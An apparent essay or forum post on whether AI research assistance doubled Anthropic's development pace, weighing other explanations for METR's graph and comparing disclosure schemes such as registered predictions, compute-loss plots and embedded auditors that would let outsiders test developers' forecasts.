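Progress could be twice as fast without AI alone having doubled the pace. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, other causes would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate on their own. Readers can't find out what all of those causes were. In one quotation, an Anthropic researcher names a favored explanation for the acceleration, but the published text replaces it with "[redacted non-AI factor]".

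### Other explanations for the same graph

Outsiders can examine METR's graph of AECI scores better than any other part of its case. Besides the version with a jump at the first Mythos model, dprkay drew one in which the slope changes ten weeks after that model became available inside Anthropic, because a better research assistant needs time to produce better models. In that version, the later slope is 1.69 times the earlier one.

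dprkay also notices that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and suspects that they are different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the internal scores contain fewer independent observations than the number of points suggests.

Nobody from METR has replied in dprkay's thread. The assessment's scores from newer unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible than a single jump, which answers the simplest version of the objection. dprkay accepts this, and suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate.

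METR's statement about compute does not fully rule out a jump. As dprkay points out, it could mean only that training compute did not start growing faster. In that case, one unusually large model could still have shifted later scores onto a higher trend line. Anthropic has not published the compute used for each data point, which would settle the question.

The choice may matter less than it seems for next year's forecast. The recent Mythos trends in dprkay's comparison all rise by 27 to 29 points a year, so extending them for a year would give similar scores. The trends differ more in what they imply about causes. If a larger model explains part of the rise, AI's help with research explains less of it, and a forecaster has less reason to expect the pace to double again. The same is true if the rise is due to Anthropic's late adoption of large-scale RL, which is nostalgebraist's explanation.

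OpenAI's internal data also challenge METR's estimate. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen by about 900 percent since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large effect too, unless the two companies use AI very differently. This is modest evidence against the estimate, since researchers could be running better experiments instead of more of them. Publishing the same figures for Anthropic would help test the argument.

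### Five ways to let outsiders test more

Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers, according to oaoage. That could help the companies agree on limits, but it would not help public forecasters. Other kinds of disclosure would let outsiders test particular parts of a forecast.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could test | Cost to the developer | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
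| Loss on a shared test set | Whose base model predicts the same text best | Rivals learn how good the base model is | Train on similar text, or choose a favorable test format |
| Loss plotted against compute | The exponent, and how much better recipes help | Rivals learn how efficient the recipe is | Leave out runs, or count only some of the compute |
| Predictions registered before a run | How often forecasts miss, and by how much | Low if the developer uses relative units | Make many predictions and reveal only the best |
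| Index scores for internal models | Whether the trend changes before new models come out | Rivals learn what is coming | Train for the benchmarks, or select which models to show |
| Auditors inside the company | Almost anything, but only the auditors can test it | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Refuse requests, or redact the findings |

OpenAI's losses are hard to compare with Anthropic's mainly because each company tests on its own code. A shared test set would remove that obstacle. An independent body could collect text written after the models' training data ended and report loss per byte, so that the choice of tokenizer wouldn't matter. But a developer is unlikely to hand over its best base model, and if it runs the test itself, it sees the text and could train on it, so the body would need new text for every round. New text still wouldn't answer Anthropic's objection, reported by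 oaoage, that developers can shift the loss through their training choices and the format of the test.

Plotting loss against compute would reveal more about both scaling and the recipe. Relative units, like those OpenAI used for GPT-4, would hide the absolute amount of compute but still show the exponent. A developer could cheat most easily by leaving out some compute, such as what another model used to write training data. If the developer omitted the same share from every run, the exponent would stay the same. But if it counted all the compute of its smallest run and only half the compute of a run 1,000 times larger, a true exponent of 0.176 would appear to be 0.196.

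Auditors could check the figures against a company's records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, its owner and the data it used, then publish how they divide their compute among activities such as research and serving customers, with a third party verifying the result. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, but similar logs could help auditors check a scaling plot. They warn that a company could run work on computers outside the logs or label capabilities research as something else. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. An error of that size in a single run's compute would change the reducible loss predicted by the C4 curve by only about 1 percent.

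Registering predictions is a much smaller burden for a developer. Before a run, the developer saves its prediction and a random string in a file, then publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. Nobody can recover the prediction from the hash. After the run, the developer releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. OpenAI's coding forecasts for GPT-4 had no such record.

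The weak point of registered predictions is that a developer could reveal only the successful ones. If it registered ten different predictions, each with a 20 percent chance of coming close, it would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. To prevent this selection, the developer would have to number its predictions and reveal all of them by a fixed date, including those for runs it abandoned. A developer whose 80 percent ranges contained the result only half the time would then have about a 5 percent chance of getting eight or more out of ten right, compared with about two thirds for a well-calibrated developer.

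Adding index scores for recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic published three more scores for unreleased models in December. The drawback is that competitors learn how strong its next products may be. Outsiders can't rerun the benchmarks on an unreleased model, and a developer could leave out a disappointing one. A rule to score every large model at a fixed stage of training would therefore make the figures much more useful.

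Auditors inside the company could enforce such a rule. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk of leaks. METR (2026) limits that risk by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

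Access to private data doesn't guarantee a sound audit. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) was an early review based partly on unredacted material, and METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the process. An auditor who can choose which records to inspect and publish a list of refused requests is harder to mislead than one who sees only records the developer selected.

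Auditors could also make registered predictions more reliable by confirming when the developer made each forecast, counting the abandoned runs, and publishing the percentage errors without any loss or compute figures. METR has already seen Anthropic's forecasts for one future model. If Anthropic let METR see the results and publish the errors, forecasters would learn how accurate one frontier developer's private predictions were.
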